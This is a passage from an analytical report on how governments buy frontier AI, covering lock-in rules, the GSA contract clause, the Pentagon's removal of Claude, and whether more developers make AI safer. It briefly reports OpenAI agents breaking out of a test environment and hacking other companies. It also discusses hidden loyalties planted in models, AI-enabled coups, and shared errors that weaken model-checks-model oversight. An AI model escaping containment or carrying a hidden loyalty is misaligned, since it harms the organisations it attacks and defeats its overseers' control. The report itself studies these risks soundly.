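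The law also limits the conditions that the US government can attach to its contracts. Presidents have long set such conditions, as Roosevelt did in 1941 when he barred racial discrimination by defence contractors. Eyre notes that, up to 2015, courts upheld the later orders that opponents challenged. In a 1979 case, the test was whether a condition had a "sufficiently close nexus" to economy and efficiency in government purchasing. Courts later split over whether the same law allowed a Covid-19 vaccine mandate for contractors. A ban on exit fees in the government's own cloud contracts would easily pass the 1979 test. A rule about how a cloud company treats AI developers that the government doesn't buy from would be harder to defend, since it would mainly benefit someone other than the government.

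Eyre also wants contracts to bar suppliers from training their own models on government data, so that the winner of one contract doesn't gain an advantage in the next. That removes one source of entrenchment with little downside for the buyer, but it won't do much for a newcomer that lacks money for computing power.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group in Washington, has urged agencies to use their purchasing power mainly to get AI that is tested, transparent and safe to use. Such requirements can put newcomers at a disadvantage. If they cost every bidder $5 million to meet, that is trivial for Anthropic but 5 percent of a year's revenue for a startup with a $100 million contract. An agency could avoid this by paying for the tests itself.

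The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, has argued for separating the companies that supply computing from the businesses that depend on it. Separation would have the same aim as Eyre's nondiscrimination rules, but it would require a law or an antitrust case, and its effect would not depend on how much the government buys. It could also cut off the kind of investment from cloud companies that helped Anthropic become OpenAI's strongest rival.

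## How governments buy frontier AI now

US federal orders are too small to decide how many frontier developers survive, but the rules on those orders affect how easily an agency can leave its supplier. Since 2025 the government has written several such rules for AI. It has also accepted chatbots for a dollar or less from the largest developers, and spent more than half a year removing one developer's model from the military's classified networks.

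### What the budget office requires

The Office of Management and Budget told agencies in its 2025 memorandum M-25-22 to include lock-in protections in their AI contracts. The memorandum applies to contracts for which agencies requested bids on or after 30 September 2025, and to older contracts extended after that date. Agencies must also test systems before buying them, as far as practicable, and any independent tests they run later must use their own data, which the vendor should not see. An agency with its own tests can try a competitor's model quickly, so this requirement may do more to keep switching possible than the general language on portability.

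Contracts must also forbid vendors to train commercial models on non-public government data unless the agency agrees, much as Eyre proposed.

A footnote lists selling practices that agencies can reward when they compare bids. These include setting public, uniform prices, giving equal treatment to other firms that build on the vendor's products, and avoiding minimum spending requirements, tied sales and exclusive discounts. The list is a mild version of Eyre's nondiscrimination rule, but agencies are free to ignore it.

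The memorandum exempts common commercial products that have AI built in, such as a word processor that suggests text, which leaves a gap where bundling is strongest. It still covers a word processor that an agency buys mainly for its AI features, but it is hard to tell whether the exemption applies when a company adds a full assistant to office software that the agency already has.

The advice on ending a contract is also weaker than it looks. An agency that decides not to extend should work with the vendor on access to data and a plan for transferring it, but the vendor only has to do what the contract already requires. The agency therefore needs to negotiate these terms at the start, while the vendor still wants the business.

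### GSA's contract clause from March to October

M-25-22 tells agencies what to cover in AI contracts but leaves the wording to them. GSA has since written standard wording and released the first public draft in March 2026, shortly after the government's break with Anthropic. *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, by the law firm Burr & Forman, called the draft the most comprehensive attempt so far to define what contractors owe the government when they supply AI.

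GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) had strong portability terms. It required contractors to provide tools to export all government data, including past conversations, uploaded documents and custom knowledge bases, in open formats. The export also had to preserve the links between records so that another system could rebuild them. These terms would have covered much of the stored context that a plain right to "data" can miss.

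Another sentence in the draft banned proprietary technologies that "create vendor dependencies". Taken literally, that would rule out every closed model, because only the developer and its chosen hosts can run one. The draft also let an agency and its contractor rewrite the portability and model-replacement terms in individual orders, so a contractor with a product the agency badly wanted could have negotiated them away.

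GSA published a revised version for comment in June and the final text at the end of September. The main differences were:

| Term | March draft | June proposal | October clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All AI systems | Language models, unless they come inside common commercial products or are incidental to the purchase | Language models, including office tools in which the model is a material feature |
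| Access to old and new models together | 30 days for major versions, 15 for minor ones | Overlap kept, with 30 days' notice before a replacement | 30 and 15 days, with looser terms if an outside developer retires the model |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Criteria on ownership, legal jurisdiction and foreign influence | Contractors need not pass foreign-control terms down to fully open models |
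| Suppliers behind the contractor | Contractor answers for all of them | Separate duties for four kinds of supplier | Duties for subcontractors that handle government data |

The June version kept the portability requirements largely unchanged, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). The software industry group BSA asked GSA to revise them. Agencies subject to M-25-22 need terms against lock-in whatever the standard clause contains.

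The final text kept the overlap between old and new models, but *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) points out that the contractor only has to make "reasonable efforts" to provide it. If another company controls the model, the contractor must pass on the retirement notice within five business days and do its best to offer the successor once it is available.

On 30 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. A contractor that took the full five business days to tell its agency would do so on 7 October, leaving the agency 54 days before the retirement. OpenAI planned to shut down its tool for testing models on 30 November too, so a customer that had built its tests there had to replace them as well as any retiring model.

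The overlap makes it easier to accept a newer model from the same developer, but it doesn't help an agency move to a rival. An agency with 30 days to check the successor and no tested alternative will probably take the successor. The final clause also has a provision that is more useful for comparing suppliers, which lets the government run its own automated benchmarks on the system its staff use and requires the contractor to make best efforts to provide the tools.

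The clause's privacy terms can make it harder for an agency to move its work to another supplier. When a contract ends, the contractor must delete government data and any custom work, including adjusted model parameters and search indexes, unless the agency tells it otherwise in writing. An agency that wants to keep using this material has to retrieve it first. If the agency paid to fine-tune an open-weight model, it can take the adjusted model to another host, but adjustments to a closed model can't be used elsewhere because the developer keeps the underlying model.

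Existing suppliers have little room to refuse the clause. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* gave 6 November as the planned date for adding it to GSA's main purchasing schedule. Capture Corner, a newsletter for contractors, wrote that under an earlier planned update, companies would have 60 days to accept the change or lose their place on the schedule. If the November update followed the same timetable, they would have until about 5 January 2027.

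### How the clause treats open-weight models

The limits on foreign AI affect lock-in because they determine which open-weight models, offered by competing hosts, an agency can turn to. The March draft banned any AI component that a foreign entity had made or controlled, which would have excluded models from Mistral in France as well as Chinese ones.

In June, GSA replaced the ban with criteria. Contractors had to use, as much as they could, models whose developers were incorporated in the United States and could not be forced by a foreign government to reveal government data. Companies under the influence of an adversary government could not develop or run the core model. Minor foreign components, such as open-source software, were allowed if they added no security risk.

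The June version created another obstacle, which affected American open models too, by requiring contractors to pass legal duties down to the model's developer. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download may have no relationship with the contractor and never see government data. Nvidia argued that such publishers could not comply, so the rule would exclude their models (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir, which offers other companies' models on its own platform, objected to being held responsible for models it did not control and asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

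Both companies had a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone who runs open models. But their practical point was sound, and GSA accepted much of it. Under the October clause, duties pass only to subcontractors that handle government data (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors don't have to pass down the foreign-control terms for fully open models, whose developers publish code and training data as well as parameters.

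GSA did not extend that exception to open-weight models, presumably because outsiders can't inspect their training data for signs of tampering, as they can with a fully open model. The exception therefore leaves out the open models closest to the frontier, because their developers generally publish only the parameters.

If GSA keeps Chinese models out, a federal agency's best open-weight alternative is Amazon's Ergo, which by Raschka's estimates is about twice as far behind the frontier as China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The government may have good security reasons for accepting the larger gap, but it lets closed developers charge a little more.

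### What it costs to be allowed to sell

A cloud service generally needs approval under FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud products, before an agency can use it. In a 2024 review, GAO found that cloud companies' estimates of their own approval costs ran from about $300,000 to $3.7 million. Suppose approval costs $2 million and a supplier keeps half of each sale after the cost of serving the customer. The supplier then needs $4 million in federal sales to pay for the approval. A developer with $400 million in federal sales would spend 1 percent of its margin on the same approval.

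FedRAMP began testing a faster, more automated authorization process in 2025 and gave priority to AI assistants. This should lower the cost for small firms, though companies with large compliance staffs also get authorized sooner.

GSA's clause adds to these fixed costs. The March draft required documents including compliance evidence, bias-testing methods and disclosures of known limitations, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*. In the March commentary *GSA's Proposed AI Clause*, Letson, Fuentes and two colleagues warned that the terms could become a barrier to entry for smaller companies. PSC (2026), a trade group for government contractors, asked GSA to phase the clause in and cut burdens that could fall disproportionately on some firms.

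In the final version, GSA capped what a supplier owes if it loses its contract for breaking the clause's rules on unbiased output. The supplier must pay the agency's reasonable costs of removing the system, but only up to 25 percent of the affected order, or $1 million on a $4 million order. The March draft set no limit, so a small company might not have survived the bill.

The first developers to get government-wide AI deals were large or very well funded. *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (Konkel, 2026) describes a deal with a Maryland software company, which will offer agencies discounts until September 2028. OneGov, a GSA programme, was about 18 months old when the article appeared in October 2026.

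### A dollar or less

GSA started OneGov in April 2025 to buy software directly from its makers as a single large customer. Agencies had often bought separately through resellers. That August, OpenAI offered federal agencies ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency for a year, and Anthropic offered Claude for $1. Google then priced Gemini at 47 cents per agency, and xAI priced Grok at 42 cents for 18 months. Microsoft made its Copilot assistant free for up to a year for agencies with G5, its most expensive office licence.

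These offers all came before 30 September 2025, when the lock-in terms of M-25-22 took effect. An offer at 42 cents does not formally require an agency to buy from one vendor, so it may not count as an exclusive discount of the kind the memorandum's footnote warns about. But it can have the same result, because a rival without the money to give its product away can't match it.

In November 2024, ProPublica reported on an earlier case. After a White House meeting on cybersecurity in 2021, Microsoft offered federal agencies free upgrades to its G5 security products for a limited time, and consultants to install them. Former employees told ProPublica that the company expected agencies to pay for the products once the free period ended, because replacing them would be expensive and disruptive. The upgrades also displaced other security vendors and brought business to Microsoft's cloud. Procurement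 lawyers questioned whether the offers complied with rules on competition and gifts. Microsoft said it had responded to an urgent government request to improve security.

Some agencies that took free Copilot in 2025 may have added it to licences that began with the earlier free offer.

Whether a free year saves an agency money depends on what it pays afterward. Suppose an agency with 10,000 staff would normally pay $20 per person per month, or $2.4 million a year, and a developer offers the first year for $1. During that year, staff build prompts, shared documents and automated tasks that would cost $3 million to move. By the formula for the bank's switching cost, the developer can then charge $1 million a year more than a rival for the next three years. The agency saves $2.4 million in the first year but could pay $3 million extra over the next three. If it spent $500,000 during the free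 year on keeping its work portable, and this halved the switching cost, it could lose at most $2 million, including the $500,000. It would then come out at least $400,000 ahead.

Unlike Microsoft's, the AI offers came from several developers at about the same time, so an agency could try four assistants for less than $3 and find out which worked best. Chat assistants are also easier to replace than security software, which has to connect to every account and computer in a department. For both reasons, the OneGov offers were less likely to lock agencies in, at least while staff used the assistants mainly for chat.

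Robles reported that OpenAI's OneGov deal changed to usage pricing in September 2026, as the Anthropic and Gemini agreements neared expiry. Usage pricing makes it cheaper to keep several suppliers. At $20 per person, the agency in the example pays $4.8 million a year to give all its staff two assistants, even if they only split the same work between the two. Under usage pricing, splitting that work costs nothing extra if the two developers charge similar rates. A developer can undo this by giving bigger discounts to customers that buy more, as cloud companies do.

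GSA opened USAi, its shared AI platform, in August 2025. It offered the platform free at first but has since introduced fees. Agencies pay these on top of the cost of the models, so the fees reduce what an agency saves by switching. A fixed fee would burden small agencies most, and they have the most to gain from a shared platform.

Central purchasing also makes it easy to remove a supplier from many agencies at once. When the administration broke with Anthropic in February 2026, GSA removed the company from both USAi and GSA's main purchasing schedule. GSA restored Anthropic to the schedule on 3 April, after a federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction, according to Capture Corner.

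### Taking Claude off classified networks

Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks largely through Palantir, which built it into software for analysing intelligence and planning operations. On 6 March 2026 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave military commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, CBS News reported. The deadline was 2 September, with exemptions allowed for mission-critical work that had no workable alternative.

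Officials said about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September, 188 days after the order. At the same average speed, the rest would have taken about three more weeks, which fits their forecast of finishing by October. But the last part of a migration is often the hardest, particularly if the exemptions went to the work that depended most on Claude.

Other accounts were less positive. Military users and contractors told Reuters in March that they considered Claude better than its replacements. One official said Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Some staff had gone back to spreadsheets for tasks Claude had done, and Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Much of that rebuilding probably happened over the summer, so these early complaints are consistent with the officials' later figure.

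The 90 percent figure is hard to interpret without knowing what officials counted. If they counted separate tasks, they could have moved 90 small tasks out of 100 and left the ten that made up most of the work. The figure also doesn't measure whether the new systems perform as well. If an office gets less done because it switched to a weaker model, that loss won't appear in any budget.

Civilian departments moved much faster. Within days of the February break, the State Department changed the model behind its internal chatbot from Claude to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A chatbot that passes questions to a model is easy to connect to a different model. But GPT-4.1 was almost a year old, so the department may have given up some quality to switch quickly. The military took longer to switch because other software depended on the model and the Pentagon had to approve replacements for classified use.

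The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) told its staff in March to use ChatGPT or Gemini instead of Claude. In October, news reports said it had made a sole-source award to Anthropic. HHS could leave Anthropic and later return, so switching was evidently not prohibitively difficult. Yet it chose one supplier without a competition, even though it had access to rival assistants at almost no cost.

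Anthropic had to challenge the government in two courts because officials had relied on two different laws. The California injunction helped it with civilian agencies, but in April the D.C. Circuit appeals court declined to suspend the Pentagon's designation while it considered the case. By the time it ruled on 25 September, most of the classified work had already moved off Claude. A request for rehearing followed. Even a final victory for Anthropic would not reverse that move, because returning to Claude would require another round of testing, rebuilding and approval.

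Changing models took buyers anywhere from a few days' work to more than six months, depending mainly on how much other software relied on the model. The longest change, at the Pentagon, was backed by a direct order, a fixed deadline and a very large budget. An ordinary agency that wants to leave because of a price rise would have none of these, so it might take longer or not try. But the Pentagon had not prepared for the change, and it might have avoided most of the delay if it had kept a second model approved and tested from the start.

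### One supplier out, several in

While Claude was the only approved model, the Pentagon's classified AI work had a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, of 10,000, the maximum. In May 2026, the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies to supply AI for classified networks: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX. Not all of them are rival frontier developers. Nvidia mainly makes chips, and Amazon and Microsoft matter most as hosts, although both also build models.

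The change's effect on supplier concentration depends on how the Pentagon split the work. If Google, OpenAI and SpaceX each had 30 percent in September and Anthropic had the remaining 10, the index was 2,800. If one of the three had all 90 percent, it was 8,200, not much lower than before. Seven agreements make the lower figure possible, but the Pentagon's cloud contracts show that most of the money can still go to one or two of the companies that sign.

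GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work, also began with one supplier. It opened in December 2025 with only Google's Gemini, so staff had eight months to get used to Gemini before Grok and ChatGPT joined. The number of suppliers rose from one to three, but their shares of use may have changed much less.

Removing Anthropic also means that an office that wants one of the two strongest public models for classified work can now use only OpenAI's. The office is probably safer with several good models than it was with one excellent one, but it can't make the two leading developers compete on price.

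The dispute had little effect on the wider market. Moving $200 million a year from Anthropic to OpenAI would lower the HHI for those two firms by roughly two points, from about 5,030. No new frontier developer emerged because of the dispute.

### European Union and UK rules

Public bodies in the European Union buy AI under the same procurement directive as other goods and services. It applies to central government contracts worth €140,000 or more. A public body that does not divide a large contract into lots must explain why, and one that does may limit how many lots a single bidder can win. This optional limit resembles the caps on suppliers' shares discussed for split awards. Public bodies normally can't name a brand in their requirements, and when they must, they have to accept equivalents. The directive has no special terms for frontier models. The Data Act gives public bodies, like other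 customers, the right to switch cloud provider.

The European Commission has published model contract clauses for public bodies that buy AI, and updated them in 2025. One set is for high-risk systems, such as those used in decisions about jobs or benefits, and a lighter set is for other systems. The clauses are voluntary and cover matters such as documentation, data and human oversight.

The Commission has gone further towards choosing suppliers by origin when buying its own cloud services. In October 2025 it opened a tender for up to four providers, worth up to €180 million over six years. It scored bidders on "sovereignty", including how far foreign laws and suppliers could affect the service. Splitting the work among several providers prevents complete dependence on one, but the tender averages at most €30 million a year, about a quarter of 1 percent of what UK customers alone spent on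 cloud services in 2024. As with GSA's limits on foreign models, the main purpose is to reduce foreign control, and a more varied market would be a side effect.

The UK's Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, requires public bodies to consider whether they could split a contract into lots, and to give reasons if they reasonably could but don't. They must also consider whether small firms face barriers to bidding and whether they can remove those barriers. Ministers can put a supplier on a debarment list on national security grounds, but they must first notify the supplier and hear its case, which would make a sudden exclusion like Anthropic's harder.

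The government has also signed agreements with individual developers outside this process. It signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI that July, and it announced a partnership with Google the same month that included free training for up to 100,000 civil servants. The memoranda are voluntary and don't award contracts, but they give the largest developers access to officials and early knowledge of what departments need. Free training makes staff familiar with one company's products, much as a chatbot sold for a dollar does.

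A later project with Anthropic was meant to limit this risk. In January 2026 the company agreed to help build an AI assistant for the government's website, starting with advice for job seekers. Its engineers were to work alongside civil servants so that the government could eventually maintain the system on its own. Such knowledge transfer is one of the protections listed in M-25-22, and it addresses the shortage of technical staff that the National Audit Office found in UK purchasing. Moving the assistant to another developer's model would still require new tests.

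## Safety with more or fewer developers

A purchasing rule that added a frontier developer would not necessarily make AI safer. Another developer would make it harder for one company to control a powerful technology, and buyers would lose less if a supplier failed. But it would also be one more competitor with a reason to hurry and one more organisation that could mishandle a dangerous model.

### A race in which precautions cost time

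*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

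A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 10, the gap between the most and least capable teams possible is ten times what a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

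Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All n teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, because a rival's AI would also have worked with probability s, but would have brought the team only 1 − e. The gain from cutting safety is therefore ε × s × e/µ. The cost is the extra chance of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

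s = µ/(e × n)

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and five choose s = 0.2, so three extra teams raise the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 percent. Enmity matters as much as numbers here. If e falls to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety and five choose 0.4.

When each team knows its own capability x but not the others', strong teams are careful and weak ones gamble, with s = x/(e(n − 1) + 1). When everyone's capability is public, only the gap between the two best teams matters. The leader sets its safety at that gap divided by e, which is just enough to make it pointless for the runner-up to cut precautions and overtake it. At e = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

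| What teams know | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 10 | Five teams, µ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more teams usually make the race more dangerous, but the importance of skill, µ, has a much larger effect. When µ is high and teams know only their own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams gamble on safety and a winner that has beaten four others is less likely to be weak. The race also becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities, which Armstrong and colleagues call surprising.

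Frontier AI is closest to the case where everyone's capability is public, because developers release models every few months and outsiders test them. In that case, extra teams raise the risk by making it more likely that the second-place team is close behind the leader. In this model, a purchasing rule would therefore do little harm by supporting a developer far behind the leaders, but a lot by helping a runner-up catch up with the leader.

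Taken literally, the model also implies that two tied leaders take no precautions at all. Anthropic and OpenAI had the same score on Epoch AI's index in November 2026, and both still take some. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked at least two other companies, and chief executive Sam Altman said this had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Developers also have to think about customers, staff, lawsuits and their next AI system, whereas the model's teams race only once and the winner takes everything. A developer that can recover from losing a round has less reason to skip precautions.

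However, the model includes only disasters caused by the winner, and a losing team can also have a serious accident. If each developer had an independent 1 percent chance of one in a year, the chance of at least one would be 3.9 percent with four developers and 7.7 percent with eight. Even a developer several months behind adds to this risk if its models are capable enough to do harm.

### Agreeing to slow down

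Developers could escape the race by agreeing on precautions, which is easier for a small group. If they check on each other directly, there are three pairs to check among three developers and 28 among eight. A shared auditor would need only one check per developer, but every developer would still have to accept the same terms.

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international way of slowing AI development. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

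*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) lists Anthropic's requirements for a useful pause. Several well-funded developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to verify that the others had stopped. A pause by the American leaders alone would not meet these requirements. The best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind by Raschka's estimate, so its developer could catch up during a longer pause.

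US competition law is another obstacle to a joint pause. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn, regardless of the reasons, agreements between competitors to limit output. A joint pause looks much like such an agreement. Safety may not be a defence, because in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

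Felstead applies this to a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and the others stop work on similar models. If each developer decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but nothing obliges the others to stop. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend than a formal pact. But the commitments, notifications and penalties that would make a pause work are also the evidence a plaintiff would use to prove an illegal agreement.

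On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, before the companies had signed any pact, subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. The subscribers argue that the companies made an illegal deal among rivals that reduced the value of their subscriptions, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They accept that each company may slow down by itself. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they object in their complaint to "collective restraint". Public support for a proposal seems weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed text, but even a weak case can make company lawyers cautious.

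Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. The waiver has found few friends:

- Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that want both safety rules and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.
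- The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).
- Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it a ruse.
- Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the competition agencies. The Chamber is a business lobby, though its experts were hardly lenient towards the AI companies. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

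In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing antitrust law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

The suspicion is reasonable, because the same conditions that help a few companies agree on safety also help them agree on prices. Three companies that meet regularly to compare release schedules could raise their prices without discussing them.

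Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, with President Trump as host. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the one-page text sets out "four layers of controls and auditing", which bring in outside evaluators and give boards an independent oversight role. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei, who had wanted a slowdown, called it only "a start".

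*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies did not promise to build or release less, so the accord carries much less antitrust risk than a pause but does nothing to slow the race. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies had agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

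The accord somewhat supports the claim that small groups agree more easily, since the six companies signed it 17 days after Amodei's essay. But the text was short and required little of them, and the group did not include Amazon or any Chinese developer.

### Power in one company or project

The extreme case of having fewer developers would be a single Western project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The research organisation Forethought considered this option in a rough research note, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A single project could end the race among Western companies, though it might still race with China. Forethought was very unsure whether centralising would be good or bad overall, but tentatively guessed that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. It recommended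 working on ways to make either arrangement go well instead of pushing for a single project.

A single project would have no domestic rival whose models outsiders could compare with its own, and staff who objected to its plans would have nowhere similar to work. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described a more direct danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report that Forethought published. A leader who wants to seize power illegally normally needs the help of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. The report describes three ways in which advanced AI could remove that check:

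- Leaders could replace people with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- A developer could build a hidden loyalty into models that the government or military then uses.
- A few people could have sole access to capabilities that help with a coup, such as planning, cyberattacks or weapons design.

Purchasing rules can reduce some of these dangers. If an army splits its AI work among three developers instead of buying every model from one, a hidden loyalty in one developer's models affects only part of that work. The army can also use one developer's models to look for odd behaviour in another's. Sole access is also harder to keep when other developers are a few months behind. But buying from several developers does little to protect the public from a head of government who wants obedient AI, because if one developer refuses to supply it, the government can ask the others.

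A second supplier helps most in an outage, but it can help much less if both suppliers run on the same cloud. Suppose two developers' services are each unavailable for 1 percent of the year, or about 88 hours. If their failures are independent, both would be down together for about 53 minutes a year. If they share a cloud that causes half of each one's downtime, they would be down together for at least 44 hours.

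A second supplier also makes it easier to withdraw an unsafe model. If a hospital has only one model and the developer finds a dangerous fault in it, the hospital must either keep using it or stop the work that depends on it. A hospital with a tested alternative can switch to that instead, so the developer faces less pressure from customers to keep the faulty model running.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

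Another reason to want more developers is that they may take different approaches to safety and so not all have the same blind spots. Corrigan's worry about a "digital monoculture" rests on the same idea. If the idea is right, a buyer could use one developer's model to check another's. Researchers have tested it by counting how often models make the same mistakes, and the results are discouraging.

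Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On a Stanford leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed at random. On a second leaderboard, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

Choosing models from different developers reduced shared errors only slightly on the Stanford leaderboard. After adjusting for accuracy, two models from the same developer agreed on their errors about 2 points more often than two from different developers. A model one standard deviation more accurate than average shared about 5 points more of its errors with others. On the second leaderboard, which covered open models, a shared developer added 7 points and a shared architecture added 8, so choosing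 carefully can still matter. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. A buyer that insists on two frontier suppliers is therefore choosing from the models most likely to make the same mistakes.

In a simulated job market, Kim and colleagues had each firm interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms judged applicants independently, only 0.3 percent of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. People who apply to several government offices for help could likewise be turned down by all of them, even if each office buys from a different developer.

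Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked how much a panel of models is really worth. Nine models from seven model families, including OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's, judged how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it or contradicts it. For k models whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes is

k/(1 + (k − 1) × φ)

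The measured φ was 0.391, so nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. By the same formula, two suppliers are worth 1.4 votes and four are worth 1.8, and adding more can never raise the total above 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for its best member. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94 percent. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, and deliberately included many items that people disagree on, so some of these errors were differences of opinion.

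Results are similar for questions with checkable answers. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models from 21 providers the same 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 problems (5.2 percent), compared with the 2.3 percent expected from the correlations between pairs of models. No method of choosing among the models' answers could have solved those problems. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model look wrong. Still, the result suggests that testing suppliers two at a time can make a group of them look safer than it is.

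Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured the failure that matters most when one model checks another, which is that both accept the same false claim. If the two models wrongly accept a share p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both accept a share

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Researchers tested 15 open-weight models from five families on five datasets, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another kind of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

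The formula shows why using models from different families helps so little. If two models each accept 20 percent of false claims and their correlation is 0.36, both accept the same 9.8 percent of false claims. Replacing one with an equally accurate model from another family, at a correlation of 0.26, lowers this to 8.2 percent. Replacing it instead with a model that accepts only 10 percent of false claims, at the original correlation, lowers it to 6.3 percent. A buyer who wants a reliable checker should usually choose the more accurate model, even if it comes from the same developer.

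These studies all counted wrong answers to test questions, not dangerous behaviour. Models learn from similar data, so they plausibly share mistakes about facts. But if one developer planted a hidden loyalty in its models or had a security flaw, its rivals' models would probably be unaffected. Using more suppliers therefore protects a buyer well against outages and misconduct at one company, but poorly against errors that come from how the whole industry trains its models. Tests that don't depend on another model, such as the buyer's own cases with known answers, would catch more of these shared errors.

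### Safeguards as something to bargain over

Developers limit what customers can do with a model through contract terms and by training the model to refuse some requests. A limit that blocks work a buyer wants done affects the buyer much as a higher price does. Suppose an agency plans three years ahead and switching developers would cost it $7 million. If its developer's limits cost it $2 million a year compared with a rival's, switching would save it only $6 million over that period, so it stays and the developer can keep its limits. If a portability rule cuts the switching cost to $4 million, the agency can credibly threaten to leave unless the developer relaxes its limits.

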